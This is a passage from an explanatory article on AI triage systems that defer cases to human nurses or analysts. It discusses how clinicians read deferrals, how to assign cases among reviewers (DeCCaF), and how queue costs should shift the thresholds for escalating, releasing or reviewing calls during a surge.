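Hiding the bad predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra omissions. Clinicians may have taken the missing pneumonia prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have pneumonia, especially when a heart failure score appeared next to it. All of them had ticked a box to confirm that a deferral didn't mean the condition was absent.

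Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with the no-AI column. But tiredness alone is a poor explanation, because unneeded treatments did not increase. Omissions rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, though the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

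In the worked example, the same 11-point rise in the miss rate, from 10% to 21%, would halve the escalation threshold from 6.5% to 3.2%. The wording of a message can therefore matter as much as many of the costs in the formula. Emergencies were 1% of all the invented cases but 2.4% of the deferred ones, so a deferral should make a nurse more alert to an emergency, and reading "deferred" as "nothing found" would be a mistake. A message saying that the system could not rule out an emergency would be more accurate, but neither study tested one.

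### Sharing cases among several reviewers

When there are several reviewers, the system also has to decide who gets each case. Sending each case to the best person available can waste that person's time. Suppose two nurses can each take one more call. Nurse A has a 95% chance of judging the first call correctly and a 90% chance on the second. Nurse B's chances are 90% and 60%. If A takes the first call and B the second, the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. If B takes the first and A the second, it is 1.80.

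*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method that automates this kind of choice. One model estimates the probability that a case is positive. A second estimates how likely each reviewer is to judge that case correctly, and training it requires only one reviewer's decision per past case. A solver then assigns a batch of cases, such as a day's work, to maximize the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding anyone's workload limit. The method gives more serious errors more weight when it trains the two models.

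Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on applications for bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent, with nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The gain was least reliable when a missed fraud was treated as 88 times as bad as a false alarm, the cost ratio most like that of triage. At that ratio, DeCCaF did no better than assigning cases at random with the smaller of two sets of alerts, but it cut the cost by about 15% with the larger set. The second model also ranked the analysts' chances of being right worse than guessing would at this ratio.

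The test required the AI and each analyst to take roughly a tenth of the alerts, so it shows how to distribute reviews but not how many to request. A telephone service also can't wait until the end of the day to assign its calls. And if the best nurse gets the hardest calls, her error rate will look worse than her colleagues', a distortion that may also have affected the Swedish figures. Alves and colleagues suggest giving each reviewer some randomly chosen cases so they can be compared fairly.

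### The price of a place in the queue

A review costs more than the nurse's time when other callers are waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculate this extra cost for a system that can either accept an AI answer or send it to an expert. If each waiting case costs *c* per time step, and the experts finish one case per step with probability *μ*, the expected cost of clearing a queue of *b* cases is

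*c* × *b*(*b* + 1) / (2*μ*)

The *b*-th case therefore adds *cb*/*μ*. With the values used in the experiments, the first case in the queue adds 0.09 and the eighth adds 0.69, on a scale where a wrong answer counts as 1. The best policy defers fewer cases as the queue grows and none when it is full. In a test on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts finished each review before the next question arrived, but it was essential when they fell behind.

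Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, reach a similar rule for social media posts. They criticise fixed thresholds because the number of posts and reviewers changes through the day. Their system sends a post for review only if the harm prevented would outweigh the delay caused, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. Both papers assume that reviewers are always right, so a triage service would have to adjust their formulas for reviewer error. Lykouris and Weng's system can also remove a post without human review, much as a triage system escalates a call, but the system that Saketos and colleagues describe has no way to escalate a case.

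If the system ignores the queue, reviewers will probably adjust to it themselves. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a person who checks AI outputs and weighs each check against the delay it causes for everything else. In one of their invented examples, when risky outputs become more common, the reviewer raises the risk threshold for checking from 11% to 33% and spends about 73% less time on an output with a 50% risk. This is a rational response to the queue, but checks become rarer and quicker when more outputs are risky. A service that measured its nurses' accuracy on a quiet day would not detect this change.

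The worked example counted a review as one-tenth as bad as a false alarm. Suppose a line receives 125 calls an hour, 1% of them emergencies, and its nurses can do 35 reviews an hour. As before, the scores follow two bell curves with an AUC of 0.95. If calls increase, the system can keep reviews at 35 an hour by counting each review as worse than before.

| Calls per hour | Price of a review | Release threshold | Escalation threshold | Reviews per hour |
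|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.10 | 0.33% | 6.5% | 28 |
| 250 | 0.33 | 0.59% | 4.3% | 35 |
| 375 | 0.50 | 0.78% | 2.8% | 35 |

The nurses work at the same speed in the middle and bottom rows. Each review has a larger downside in the bottom row because it takes the place of another call that would also have benefited.

### A morning with twice as many calls

Suppose calls to this line double from 8 a.m. to noon. With the usual thresholds, the system defers 56 calls an hour, so 84 callers are waiting by noon. Calls then return to normal, but the nurses have time for only seven extra reviews an hour, and the queue lasts until midnight. During those 16 hours, 560 deferred callers wait an average of 1.2 hours, and about eight of them have an emergency.

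The table compares ways to handle the surge. The last column shows how much harm each one adds compared with having enough nurses, measured in the equivalent number of false alarms. The calculation assumes each hour of waiting does a fifth of the harm of a miss, and it leaves out the short waits that chance would cause anyway.

| Response | Thresholds during the surge | Effect | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
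| Callers wait in order | 0.33% and 6.5% | 560 callers wait 1.2 hours on average | 172 |
| Callers wait, riskiest first | 0.33% and 6.5% | 209 low-risk callers wait 3.2 hours on average | 57 |
| Escalate more calls | 0.33% and 1.2% | 84 more escalations | 34 |
| Release more calls | 0.67% and 6.5% | 84 more releases | 11 |
| Move both thresholds | 0.59% and 4.3% | 71 more releases, 13 more escalations | 9 |

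Letting people wait does the most harm here, though it seems cautious because everyone still gets a review. Much of that harm falls on people who call after the surge has ended. Taking the riskiest callers first removes two-thirds of that harm. Even then, waiting is the best response only if an hour's delay does less than about 3% of the harm of a missed emergency, which may be true of an infected finger but not of a stroke.

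Releasing more calls does little harm because the 84 extra callers have risks between 0.33% and 0.67%. Together they include about 0.4 emergencies, or two in every five such mornings. If nurses had reviewed these calls, they would also have sent about 17 unnecessary ambulances. The policy is still uncomfortable, because a caller who would have spoken to a nurse on a quiet day gets no review on a busy one.

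Escalating the same number of calls would nearly quadruple the ambulances sent without review, from 29 to 113. A nurse would have prevented about 65 of the extra runs. If one in 50 of those delayed another emergency as badly as a miss would, the added harm would rise from 34 to about 164. Escalation without review works better for the few deferred calls with the highest risk, which is why the last policy in the table sends only 13 more.

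Calling in a second team of nurses for the morning would prevent all of this harm. That harm is equivalent to 172 false alarms if callers would otherwise wait in order, but only nine if the system would otherwise move both thresholds. A service that can move its thresholds would therefore gain much less from extra staff, at least in a surge like this one.

An epidemic would be harder to manage, because emergencies might become more common at the same time. If their share of calls also doubled, to 2%, the price of a review would rise to about 0.48 and the release threshold to about 0.75%. A caller with a 0.7% risk, who would have spoken to a nurse the week before, would then get no review.
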